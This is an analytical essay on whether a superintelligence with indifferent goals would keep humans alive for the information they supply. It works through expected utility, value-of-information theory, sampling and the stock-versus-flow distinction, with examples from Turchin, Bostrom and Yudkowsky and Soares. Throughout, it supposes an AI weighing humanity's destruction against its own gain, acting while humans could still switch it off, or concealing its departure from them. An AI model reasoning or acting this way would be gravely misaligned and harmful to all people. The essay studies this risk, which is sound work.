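# Would a superintelligence keep humans for the information they supply?

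## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A superintelligence is an agent that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Writers on AI risk often consider one with an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It is indifferent to people and has enough power to decide whether they survive. People occupy a planet whose matter and energy the AI could use. They also hold a great deal of information and produce more every day, and some of it may exist nowhere else. Some writers argue that this information gives even an indifferent AI a reason to keep humans. Others reply that the AI could get the same information from records, simulations or purpose-built minds while using fewer resources. The two sides disagree about whether what the AI could learn from humans outweighs what it would give up by keeping them.

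The literature on this question is small. In 2012 Kaj Sotala, who was writing a survey of responses to AI risk, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for examples of the claim that AIs will always need humans. His section on this claim was nearly empty. He wanted arguments that destroying humans would mean losing something irreplaceable, and already had enough sources for the separate argument that AIs would profit from trading with humans. Turchin (2017) then wrote *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter to a future AI with about forty arguments for sparing humanity. Miller (2023) wrote a second such letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares replied to arguments of this type in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, chiefly in *Will AI find us useful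 to keep around?* and *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*.

A letter that pleads for its writer's life is open to suspicion. A reader of the 2017 version told Turchin that his arguments were weak evidence at best, because he would have made them whether or not they were true. Turchin answered that one should still analyse an argument before discounting it. That seems right here, because the result of the calculation doesn't depend on who does it.

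### Goals, values and expected utility

A thing has *final value* for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if it helps the agent achieve some further goal. For the paperclip maker, paperclips have final value and steel wire has instrumental value. Knowledge can have either kind. People often want knowledge for its own sake, whereas *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes a mind that investigates the world only because doing so helps it achieve other goals. A mind like that, whose only final value is paperclips, keeps a human only if doing so leads, directly or indirectly, to more paperclips.

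*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a very intelligent agent could have a trivial goal. Its *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a particular island or calculating the decimals of pi forever. The arguments for keeping humans as a source of information are meant for the case in which this thesis is true, because if great intelligence brought concern for people with it, the question about information would hardly matter.

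The AI does not know in advance what it would learn from humans, so it has to compare courses of action whose results are uncertain. The usual assumption is that it maximises *expected utility*. A utility function *u* gives every possible outcome *o* a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. To score an action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

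EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

The agent then takes the action with the highest score. Suppose the paperclip maker counts its utility in Earths, so that one unit is the number of paperclips it could make out of the planet. If it leaves the planet to humans, it certainly loses 1 unit. Suppose there is also a one in a thousand chance that watching humans will teach it something worth 2,000 units over its lifetime. The expected gain from keeping humans is 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 units, which is 1 more than it loses. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example shows how an agent with no interest in people could keep them for a small chance of a large benefit.

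Expected utility theory lets an agent want anything, but it assumes a particular kind of rationality. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the common argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must satisfy it. An AI that weighs its options differently might reach a different conclusion from the same facts.

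### Why one motive pulls in two directions

Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue them. Acquiring resources is one such goal, because an agent can turn matter and energy into computers, space probes or defences whatever its final goal is. Acquiring information is another, because an agent that knows more tends to choose better. Human bodies and the Earth are raw material, and human brains, archives and behaviour are things to learn from. The same reasoning gives an agent a motive to use humanity up and a motive to study it, and doesn't settle which is stronger. Bostrom sets limits on the motive to study, because acquiring and keeping knowledge takes time, effort and storage, and a fact that will never change any of the agent's decisions is worth nothing to it as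 a means.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) mathematically model an agent's motive to use things up. They divide the universe into regions and let the agent's total utility be the sum of its utilities for each region. The agent is indifferent to a region if its utility stays the same whatever state that region is in. They prove that such an agent loses nothing by acting in the region and taking resources from it, provided the operation yields at least as many resources as it uses and does not draw on resources the agent needs elsewhere. If the extra resources allow a better plan for the regions it does care about, it has a reason to take them. An AI's indifference to humans therefore would not protect them. However, Benson-Tilsen and Soares count technology as a resource, as well as matter and energy. If knowledge also counts, as it seems to,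 an indifferent agent might get more from a region full of humans by observing it than by dismantling it. Which it would do depends on how much it would gain from each, which the model does not specify.

Not everyone accepts instrumental convergence. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* argues that if we know almost nothing about an agent's desires, we should not think it more likely than not that the agent will make choices that promote resource acquisition or its own cognitive enhancement. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the step from "agents tend to keep their options open" to "agents tend to take everything from everyone else". The theorems do not rule out that an agent that wants to be well placed to achieve its goals would want, for example, to be well placed to save the whales.

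These objections weaken the case for both motives. If an agent with unknown goals need not want more resources, it need not want more knowledge either. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals, but thinks it often can't be used to predict what an agent will do until we know the agent's goals. He expects it to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An AI able to decide whether humans survive is such an agent, so it is safer to assume that it would want both resources and knowledge than to assume this of weaker systems.

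### Three forms of keeping

"Keeping humans" can mean three different things. *Full retention* means human civilisation stays alive on a habitable Earth. *Sample retention* means a limited number of humans are kept alive, on Earth or in an artificial habitat. *Record only* means scans, genomes and archives are kept, but no living humans. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes a record-only case in which an AI that cares about its history preserves human brains or stores a file of how their atoms were arranged.

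An argument for one form can easily pass for an argument for another. Take the paperclip maker again, and suppose that a thorough record would carry nine-tenths of the expected gain from information and a living sample a little more. These figures are invented like the earlier ones, in the same units:

| Form of keeping | Expected gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 1.80 | about 0 | 1.80 |
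| Sample retention | 1.90 | 0.01 | 1.89 |
| Full retention | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Full retention is still 1 unit better than taking the planet apart and keeping nothing, but it is the worst of the three forms. The AI has to compare the forms by *incremental value*, which is what each adds over the form that uses the next smallest amount of resources. A living sample adds 0.10 to the record and uses resources worth an extra 0.01, so it is worth keeping. Keeping the rest of civilisation adds another 0.10 but uses resources worth an extra 0.99, so it is not worthwhile. If the sample added only 0.005, the AI would keep the record and no people. A proof that humans are worth more to an AI than their atoms would therefore not show that it would keep any of them alive, let alone all eight billion. For each argument, we need to know which form it supports and why the forms that use fewer resources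 would not be enough.

The answer depends largely on which kind of information the AI would want. The *stock* is what it could learn from humans as they are now, including their records, genomes, memories and brain structure. The *flow* is what it could learn only by watching what they do next. Once the AI has a complete copy of the stock, it can learn nothing more from the original, so the stock gives it a reason to keep people only until it can make such a copy. To get the flow, it needs something that goes on behaving as humans do. Living humans would serve, and simulated ones might too if the simulation were good enough. An argument for keeping living humans for the flow must also show how many are needed, since a few thousand people might reveal most of what eight billion would.

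### Turchin's equation

Turchin (2021), in the revised *Message to Any Future AI*, put the whole sum into one line. With his labels shortened, it reads:

*U*(preservation) = *U*(simulation) + *U*(other uses) + *U*(deals) − *U*(risk) − *U*(atoms)

| Term | What it stands for | Does it concern information from humans? |
|---|---|---|
| + simulation | Satisfying the owners of a simulation, if the AI lives in one | No |
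| + other uses | Everything else humans could be good for | In part |
| + deals | Honouring an "acausal" bargain, one between parties who cannot communicate but can reason about each other | No |
| − risk | What the AI would gain by ending for good any threat from humans | No |
| − atoms | What it would gain from the matter in human bodies and their habitat | No |

A superintelligence might spare humans for three reasons other than the information they supply. It might be kind, meaning that it values people for their own sake. It might want to trade with them for goods, and *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines an AI that may do better by paying humans than by robbing them. Or it might fear that it is in a simulation that tests how it treats them.

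Turchin says humans will survive only if the total stays above zero at every moment of the AI's existence, since extinction is hard to undo. He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when humans could still switch the AI off and it has few other sources of material. As the AI spreads into space, both subtracted terms shrink. He concedes that the usefulness of humans may shrink too, but asserts, without showing it, that their usefulness would always exceed the value of their atoms. His one overall figure, that humans are worth at least 1 per cent of all the resources available to the AI, is a guess with no derivation.

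A larger difficulty is that the equation has a single entry for "preservation". A total above zero means that keeping humans is better than destroying them, but keeping a record of them could still be better than keeping them alive. In the invented table above, an AI could get a total above zero for full retention and a higher one for another option. The sum therefore has to be done separately for each form of preservation, with its own benefits and drawbacks. Turchin knows that the forms require vastly different amounts of resources, but he does not separate them in the equation. He discusses stored data, a small group in a space base and the whole Earth in turn, and he asks an AI that is determined to kill everyone to at least freeze or scan their brains first.

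It makes a difference to Turchin's own list of "other uses". Several entries concern labour or hardware, such as people sorting rubbish, working in factories or lending their brains as computers. Another is that a mature AI may discover uses that a young one cannot foresee, an argument that also appears in the 2023 letter as "option value". Three entries directly concern information. An AI might want to simulate the human past to estimate how often civilisations produce AIs and what alien AIs might be like. Each person holds information that would be almost impossible to reconstruct once lost. And the AI might one day trade what it knows about humans to aliens. All three draw mainly on the stock, so as they stand they support keeping an archive. Turchin himself suggests uploading people as a way to preserve what is unique in them with few resources.

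He does argue from information that the AI should spare the whole planet. Earth may be one of the most unusual planets in the universe, and nobody can tell in advance which facts about it will turn out to be critical, so the AI should preserve all of them. Taken at face value, this argument supports full retention only if no feasible record could hold what matters about a planet, and it gives no special place to the people living there. The clearest appeal to a flow of information comes from a Reddit user whom Turchin quotes. The user compares future humans to livestock in a sheltered enclosure, kept because they yield "information of some sort", but doesn't specify what information.

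## How a decision maker puts a value on information

The *value of information* can be calculated only for a specific decision that the information might improve. It is the expected gain from making that decision after an observation instead of before it. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, developed the mathematics for managers who could pay for a sample before choosing, for example before accepting a batch of purchased parts. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) works out what a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn, among other things, its rivals' lowest bid. The method requires only a list of possible acts, a probability for each state of the world and a utility for each outcome. It therefore applies to a superintelligence as well as to a manager, provided both maximise expected utility.

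### The formula and a worked example

Suppose an agent can observe a signal before it acts. Let *s* stand for a possible reading of the signal and *a* for an act. The value of the signal is

V = Σ P(*s*) × max EU(*a* | *s*) − max EU(*a*)

where "max" picks out the act with the highest expected utility. The last term is what the agent can expect if it chooses now. To get the first term, the agent goes through the possible readings, finds the best act after each, multiplies the expected utility of that act by the probability of the reading, and adds up the results.

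For example, an AI that may meet another civilisation might hope that studying humans will help it predict how that civilisation will behave. It thinks the civilisation is friendly with probability 0.7. Trading is worth 100 to the AI if the civilisation is friendly and 0 if it is hostile, while defending is worth 60 either way. If the AI has to choose now, it trades, because trading has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 = 70 and defending has a value of 60.

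With perfect information, the AI would know which kind of civilisation it faces, so it would trade with a friendly one and defend against a hostile one. Its expected value would be 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. Without the information, the best it can expect is 70, so perfect information is worth 88 − 70 = 18.

Real observations are sometimes wrong. The next table compares a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time with one that is right 60 per cent of the time. The accuracy of each signal does not depend on the kind of civilisation. Each entry is the probability of a reading multiplied by the expected utility of an act after that reading. For example, the probability that the strangers are friendly and the better signal reads "friendly" is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so trading on that reading contributes 56.

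| Act | 80% signal: "friendly" | 80% signal: "hostile" | Total | 60% signal: "friendly" | 60% signal: "hostile" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 56 | 14 | 70 | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Defend | 37.2 | 22.8 | 60 | 32.4 | 27.6 | 60 |
| Best act for each reading | 56 | 22.8 | **78.8** | 42 | 28 | **70** |

With the better signal, the AI trades after "friendly" and defends after "hostile". It expects 78.8, so the signal is worth 8.8. With the weaker signal, trading is still slightly better than defending after "hostile" (28 against 27.6), so the AI would trade whatever the reading and the signal is worth nothing. In this example, a signal has no value until it is right about 61 per cent of the time. Each percentage point of accuracy above that adds 0.46.

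Perfect information about the strangers is worth 18, and no signal can be worth more. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that a signal's value equals the value of perfect information minus the expected loss from the mistakes the agent may still make, and this loss cannot be negative. With the 80 per cent signal, the AI has a 0.06 probability of trading with a hostile civilisation, which loses it 60, and a 0.14 probability of defending against a friendly one, which loses it 40. The expected loss is 3.6 + 5.6 = 9.2, so the signal is worth 18 − 9.2 = 8.8, as before.

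This ceiling is useful because the AI can calculate it without knowing what humans would reveal. If humans could inform only this decision, and keeping them lowered the AI's payoff by more than 18, the AI could reject keeping them for their information without studying them. But humans might inform many decisions, each with its own ceiling, and some of those decisions may not have occurred to the AI yet. The AI would have to add its own estimate for those, because the formula does not provide one. This one-step formula also omits *quasi-option value*, the extra value of avoiding an irreversible act while there is more to learn.

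### Why the same fact can be priceless or worthless

The AI does learn something from the 60 per cent signal, since a "hostile" reading lowers the probability that the strangers are friendly from 0.70 to 0.61. But the signal has no instrumental value, because trading remains the better act as long as that probability is above 0.60. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a different measure, derived from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, for experiments whose aim is knowledge and not a decision. The signal carries about 0.02 bits by that measure. An agent that wanted knowledge for its own sake might give up resources to get them, but the paperclip maker would not. Even memories that exist nowhere else are therefore valuable to it only if they could change what it does.

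*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests AI agents on this distinction. The agent helps a person make a plan, and only that person knows some of the relevant facts. A solver calculates how much each missing fact could change the best plan, and some of the facts would not change it. A good agent asks only for the few facts that could change the plan.

The value of information also depends on the goal. Suppose trading with friendly strangers is worth only 50 to a second AI. It would defend regardless of what it learned, so even perfect information would be worth nothing to it. A third AI, for which the same trade is worth 1,000, would go on trading even after the 80 per cent signal indicated "hostile", so that signal is worthless to it too. Making trade more valuable therefore does not always make a given observation more valuable. One cannot work out the instrumental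 value of a human archive without knowing what the AI is trying to do.

The value of information also depends on what the agent already knows. If the first AI were already 95 per cent sure that the strangers were friendly, perfect information would be worth 3 instead of 18, and the 80 per cent signal would be worth nothing. This weakens the case for keeping humans for their information, since a superintelligence may have learned most of what it needs from physics, biology and its own experiments before it asks what people could add. By Raiffa and Schlaifer's equation, when an agent learns something about a question, the value of what remains to be learned falls on average by exactly the value of what it has just learned.

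However, an agent that knows more sometimes gains more from the next observation. Take two independent signals, each right 60 per cent of the time. Either one alone is worthless to the first AI. But if both read "hostile", the probability that the strangers are friendly falls to 0.51 and defending becomes the better act. Both give that reading with probability 0.22, and the two signals together are worth 2. An AI that already had one signal would therefore gain from getting the other. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers the reverse case, in which a person takes advice from an AI, and argues that the joint value of the two sources usually matters, rather than the value of the AI's signal alone. The same should hold when the AI decides and humans are the source, so humans should be valued by what they add to the AI's other information, which could be more or less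 than they are worth alone.

### Ranking sources without knowing the goal

Nobody knows what a future superintelligence would want, so a ranking of information sources that holds for every goal would be useful. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when such a ranking is possible. One experiment, or source of information, is more informative than another if an agent that has the first can do at least as well in every decision problem as an agent that has the second. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever one can reproduce the second experiment by adding random noise to the first. He also proved the converse for problems with two possible states, such as friendly and hostile. The QuantEcon teaching page *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the equivalence in its general form.

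The two signals in the example are easy to rank this way. If the AI reverses the 80 per cent signal at random one time in three, the result is right 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60 per cent of the time, the same as the weaker signal. So no agent could do better with the weaker signal, whatever its goal. Many pairs of sources have no such ranking. One detector might catch every hostile civilisation but raise false alarms, and another might never raise a false alarm but miss half of the hostile ones. Which detector is better depends on the payoffs.

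For any goal, living humans together with a record are at least as informative as the record alone, because the AI could always ignore the humans. The value the humans add, before subtracting the resources needed to keep them, is therefore never negative, but it could be zero, and Blackwell's result doesn't determine how large it is. But if the AI could get exactly the observations humans would have given it by adding noise to the output of some other source, that source would be at least as good as humans for every purpose.

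### How much a larger sample adds

Even if the AI wants to observe living people, it may not need many of them. Suppose it wants to know what proportion of people would behave in a certain way, such as keeping a promise that has become costly. If the true proportion is *p* and the AI observes *n* people chosen at random, the typical error of its estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The error falls as one over the square root of the sample, so halving it takes four times as many people. For a proportion near one half:

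| People observed | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 |
| 8 billion | 0.0006 |

The last half a percentage point could still matter to an agent with enormous stakes. Suppose the AI loses *K* times the square of its error, plus *c* for each person it keeps. Its expected total loss is *K* × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *c* × *n*, which is smallest when *n* = √(*K* × *p*(1 − *p*)/*c*). The best sample size therefore grows only with the square root of the stakes. If 10,000 people were the best number at first, the ratio of *K* to *c* would have to rise 640 billion-fold before eight billion became the best number. Raiffa and Schlaifer note that even a very small experiment often removes most of the loss the agent would otherwise expect. Their stopping rule is that an agent should never spend more on enlarging a sample than the loss it would expect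 without enlarging it.

Rare cases are harder to capture than averages. If one person in 100,000 has some unusual ability, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a one in ten chance of including anyone with it. An AI studying the ability could look for such people instead of sampling at random, but it would need to know what to look for before it discarded everyone else.

The square-root rule assumes that the observations are independent. For questions about whole civilisations they are not, because everyone alive shares a planet and much of a history. If any two people's observations have correlation ρ, and each has variance σ², the variance of their average is

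σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

A larger sample shrinks the second part but not the first. If the question is how often civilisations survive the invention of nuclear weapons, all eight billion people report on the same outcome, so the correlation is 1 and humanity counts as a sample of one, whatever its population.

A sample of one can still be worth having. Suppose the AI starts with no idea what share of civilisations have some feature and treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then gives the next civilisation a probability of 1/2 of having the feature. After it sees one civilisation with the feature, the probability rises to 2/3, and after a second to 3/4. Each further example with the feature moves the estimate less. Humans might therefore be an unusually valuable source on questions of this type, if the answers change what the AI does. But that value comes from human civilisation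 as a single case, and more people would not add more cases. For anything that has already happened, a thorough record might preserve most of the value.

### When it pays to look first

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent should never turn down free information. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the result back through earlier versions by Leonard Savage, Janina Hosiasson and Frank Ramsey. The table of signals above illustrates the proof. An agent that acts now must choose one row and take its total, while an agent that looks first can choose the best entry in each column. Those entries always add up to at least the total of the best row, and to more if the best act depends on the reading.

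Good's theorem implies that a superintelligence could only gain by watching humans if doing so were nearly free, since Good states the result "provided that the cost is negligible". Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* specifies that "free" information must take no money, time or opportunity. Leaving a planet to its inhabitants has a large opportunity cost, so the theorem does not apply to full retention. It applies much better to an archive. Good treated the evidence one already has as a record, and consulting that record as one more observation. A superintelligence that had already scanned the world's libraries would have almost no reason not to read them.

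The agent should make an observation only if the information is worth more than the observation costs. In the example, the 80 per cent signal is worth buying for 5 but not for 10. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to present-day language-model agents, which weigh the expected gain from asking a person a question against the mental effort the person needs to answer it.

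Working out the value of information can itself take a lot of computation. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) points out that an agent considering *m* yes-or-no observations together faces 2^*m* possible sets of results. For 30 observations that is about a billion, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The agent could evaluate the observations one at a time, but it would then miss cases like the two 60 per cent signals, which are useful only together. The 2013 paper offers a shortcut for large sets of observations that are independent once one knows which hypothesis is true, but human lives are not independent in that way. A superintelligence could calculate far more than a person can, but it too would probably have to estimate the value of humanity without checking every combination of observations.

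Some failures of the theorem come from how the agent reasons. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms uses a variation on Newcomb's problem to show that whether the theorem holds depends on the agent's decision theory. You can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a clear box that contains a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone. *Evidential decision theory* rates an act by how good the news of it would be, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Now suppose you may look inside first, and the predictions remain just as reliable for people who look. Whatever you saw, you would then take both boxes to get the extra thousand, and taking both is evidence that the opaque one is empty. An agent who follows evidential decision theory would therefore presumably refuse to look, even though looking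 is free.

An agent that cannot settle on exact probabilities may have a similar problem. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers an agent that works with a set of probabilities and judges each act by the lowest expected value it could have. Free information never harms such an agent if it can ignore what it learns, but can harm it if it must act on the signal. Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which free information can harm even an agent with exact probabilities. An observer looks at an unmarked dial with sixty positions and can read it only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so the observer would bet on "even" and lose. Wherever the hand pointed, the observer would make the wrong bet for the same reason. The case rests on the disputed idea that one can have evidence without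 knowing exactly what it is. An AI with a complete log of its own sensor readings would be less exposed to this problem than a person.

The failure that seems most relevant to a powerful AI comes from other agents. Good's proof assumes that looking at something does not change it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) cites Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 work showing that other people's responses to someone's acquiring information can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the strangers in the example notice the AI studying how civilisations behave and take it as preparation for war, so that the probability of their being friendly falls from 0.7 to 0.5. With the 80 per cent signal, the AI now expects 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70. It could have had the same by trading without looking, and if the probability fell any further, looking would leave it worse off. Humans can react too, since people who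 knew that an AI was sparing them for what they revealed would have a reason to reveal it slowly or make it up.

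## What humans could tell a superintelligence

Writers have proposed five main kinds of information from humans that might change an indifferent superintelligence's decisions. Four belong mainly to the stock and one to the flow.

| Information | Decision it could affect | Stock or flow | Does it need living people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How evolved species behave and what AIs they build | How to prepare for alien AIs | Mostly stock | Until the AI has a good record |
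| Where the AI came from and which errors it inherited | Which of its own beliefs to revise | Mostly stock | Perhaps a few, for a while |
| Individual memories, genomes and cultures | Unclear, perhaps biological engineering | Stock | Until the AI has copied them |
| A record to sell to distant civilisations | What to store and what to offer | Stock | Probably not |
| Continuing novelty | Potentially any | Flow | Yes, unless something else can supply it |

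### Evidence about other civilisations

An AI that spreads through space may meet AIs that other species have built. It could follow Turchin's suggestion of simulating the human past by rerunning history many times from slightly different starting points, to see how often people build an AI and what kind they build. The results would bear on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many planets shows no sign of anyone else. They could also help the AI decide how much to devote to defence and how quickly to claim distant resources.

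Humans would supply the starting point for these simulations and evidence of how people behave. Turchin says only that simulating the past may be harder if the AI destroys humans early in its development. In its first weeks, an AI might have little more than the internet to work from, but a few decades later it could have sequenced every genome and scanned many brains. So his argument supports keeping people until the AI has a good record of them.

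The flow of new information from humans adds less here than one might expect. The AI most wants to understand how an evolved species creates an AI, and that has already happened. What people do later, on a planet that a superintelligence controls, is poor evidence of what independent civilisations do. One exception is that if the AI withdrew and left people alone, they might build a second AI while the first one watched. But the two cases would not be independent, because the builders would share a history and much of their science. The second AI would also be a rival, so the first would have good reason to prevent it.

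To learn about an alien AI from humans, a superintelligence would also have to infer from humans to the alien species, and then from that species to the AI it built. Either inference could fail, which limits how much a more detailed record of humans could improve the superintelligence's predictions, even if a sample of one species is worth having.

### The AI's own origins

An AI that learned from human writing may have inherited human mistakes. Nearly everything in its training data passed through a human brain or an instrument that people designed. The AI might study how people perceive, remember and make mistakes, so that it can work out which of its beliefs describe the world and which reflect the habits of the people who described it.

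A superintelligence could check many of its beliefs more directly than by studying the people who reported them. If it suspects that chemists have misreported a reaction, it can run the reaction. Studying people would help mainly where it cannot repeat the observation, as with eyewitness accounts of past events. Some living people might then be useful as subjects for experiments on memory and bias, and the engineers who built the AI could explain choices they never wrote down. These are reasons to keep a small sample of people for a limited time.

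Inherited errors can also be hard to see in the data itself. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on this data came to prefer owls too, but only when both models derived from the same original model. An AI worried about such traits would want to keep its ancestors' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training logs, but keeping humans would not help it much.

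The AI also has no reason to count everything it inherited as an error. It would want to correct false beliefs, because they lead to worse decisions, but not its final goal, even if it discovered that the goal was an accident of training. For example, an AI whose final goal was to make paperclips would still want to make them after learning exactly how its designers' mistakes had produced that goal.

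### Memories, genomes and cultures

Each person holds information that no archive contains. Turchin adds that an AI could store human history and DNA for billions of years without using them, then bring people back if it found a purpose for them. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) proposes a similar "insurance" principle, under which a higher being would protect older species because some of their qualities could be lost. Van Belle gives the principle high confidence, but he calls his confidence levels subjective and says he has no empirical evidence for any of his principles.

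Van Belle writes about a sentient AI with moral beliefs. An indifferent AI would want insurance only if it could imagine a loss to its own goals that the insurance would cover. Neither he nor Turchin names a decision that an individual's memories would change. Genomes are a little easier to find a use for. They record which proteins and immune defences have worked in living bodies, so an AI that wanted to build biological machines could learn from them. Van Belle doubts that human reasoning, art or philosophy would impress a superintelligence, and suggests that it might be more interested in how human societies work, or in conscious experience that it could not reproduce.

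All of this belongs to the stock, even though some of it is hard to reach. A human genome has about three billion letters, at two bits each, so the genomes of eight billion people would fill about six exabytes uncompressed. Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold exabytes. Memories are harder to copy because they exist only in brains, and until the AI can read them there, destroying the person destroys the only copy. Until then, the AI has a reason to keep everyone, including people whose memories seem unremarkable, because it can't yet tell whose memories matter. That reason lasts only until the AI can scan a brain well enough, or perhaps until it can freeze one for later scanning.

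Much of what people know is also shared. After an AI had learned from a thousand speakers of a language, the millionth would add very little, but the last speaker of another language may hold all that remains of it. An AI that kept living people for their memories would therefore do better to choose people who know different things than to keep each group in proportion to its size.

### A record for sale

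An AI with no use for information about humans might still keep it to trade with alien AIs or, as Turchin also suggests, sell the humans themselves to a benevolent AI. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call a version of the trade with aliens the most plausible story they know in which humanity gets to go on living, though they do not consider it a happy outcome. In this story, the AI keeps records of the people who once lived and sends probes in all directions to harvest the stars. The probes meet a distant alien species defended by its own superintelligence, and some of the aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes.

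Keeping a record is worthwhile in expectation even if a sale is very unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI gives itself one chance in a million of finding a buyer, and expects the buyer to pay a thousandth of what the Earth is worth as raw material. The expected revenue is a billionth of an Earth, or about six trillion tonnes of material, while storing the record takes a few milligrams. The AI could also sell the same record many times, and nobody else could offer it.

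It is less clear why the seller would need living people. A buyer who wanted living humans could make them from a record that contained genomes and brain structure. A buyer might suspect a forgery, since a superintelligence could invent a convincing species and its history. But live specimens would not prove the record was real, because a superintelligence could manufacture those too. Some buyers might want regular news from Earth, which would require a continuing supply of new information. But news sent a million light years would be a million years old when it arrived, and the AI would have to maintain Earth all that time for a buyer it had not yet met.

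### The argument from complexity

None of these uses gives the AI much reason to keep people once it has a good record. The complexity-preservation argument does, because it depends on what humans will produce in future. It starts from the idea that learning is compression, which means finding patterns that describe many observations briefly. An agent that compresses its observations better will predict better and achieve more of whatever it wants, so an AI with almost any goal would look for complex material to learn from. It could not make this material itself, because simulation is the reverse of compression and only unpacks the consequences of rules the AI already has. Complexity from outside is scarce, because most of the universe is empty space, stars and gas, and human civilisation is the richest source anyone knows of. Destroying civilisation would destroy the AI's training data,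 and interfering with it would spoil the data, so the AI should leave people alone and expand elsewhere.

The argument applies even to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It might meet a rival that wants to turn the universe into screwdrivers, and it cannot know in advance which pattern will decide the contest. It might therefore leave Earth, keep an observer there, and never let people know it had gone.

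The first step is mostly right. A thousand tosses of a fair coin take a thousand bits to record, however carefully anyone studies them. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, anyone who has noticed can record a thousand tosses in about 470 bits on average, and can usually predict the next toss. But a perfect model of next year's fashions would compress a great deal of human behaviour without producing any paperclips for an agent whose goal is to make them. Complexity in the ordinary sense is also a poor guide to what an agent can learn, since a fair coin's tosses need the longest possible record but contain no pattern to learn.

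The claim that simulation only unpacks what is already known is wrong about learning, though it matches a result in the standard mathematical theories of information, where running a fixed rule on some data can't add any meaningful amount of information to it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these theories assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who would already have foreseen every consequence of the rule. A limited observer can learn a great deal from those consequences. Chess is a bad example for the claim. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero was given only the rules, which fit on a page. By playing against itself, it learned enough to fill a large neural network and became better than any human at both chess and Go.

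Finzi and colleagues define *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that change at each step according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A language model had to predict the row after 48 steps. With rule 15 (in the standard numbering), there was little to learn, and the model learned it quickly. With rule 30, the results looked random and the model learned almost nothing. With rule 54, it kept improving slowly and acquired a lot of structure. The three rules are equally short and take the same computing power to run. A simulator can therefore provide a lot to learn, depending on which simulation it runs.

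*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) helps distinguish what a superintelligence could learn by running its own simulations from what it could not. Two small neural networks started from random values and received no text, images or other natural data. One wrote short computer programs, and the other tried to predict their output. The first network was rewarded for output that was new to the predictor but built on what the predictor had already learned. As the two used more computing power, the predictor got steadily better at predicting real text, images, music and speech that it had never seen. A superintelligence would have far more computing power than these networks, but still a finite amount, so it too could learn from its own simulations.

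Cowsik and colleagues explain this by splitting prediction error *L* into parts:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*_c^β + *C*/*D*_u^γ

Here *E* is the error that training cannot remove, and *N* is the size of the model. *D*_u is how much universal structure the model has been trained on, meaning patterns such as repetition and nesting that occur in many kinds of data. *D*_c is how much *contingent* information it has, meaning facts that happen to be true of one particular world. The other letters are constants. Self-play can shrink the *D*_u term but not the *D*_c term, since no amount of computation will reveal the name of a river or the outcome of an election. The networks were tiny, with fewer than 25 million adjustable numbers, but the distinction between universal and contingent information does not depend on size. The researchers used some real text and DNA to choose the training settings,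 though not for the training itself.

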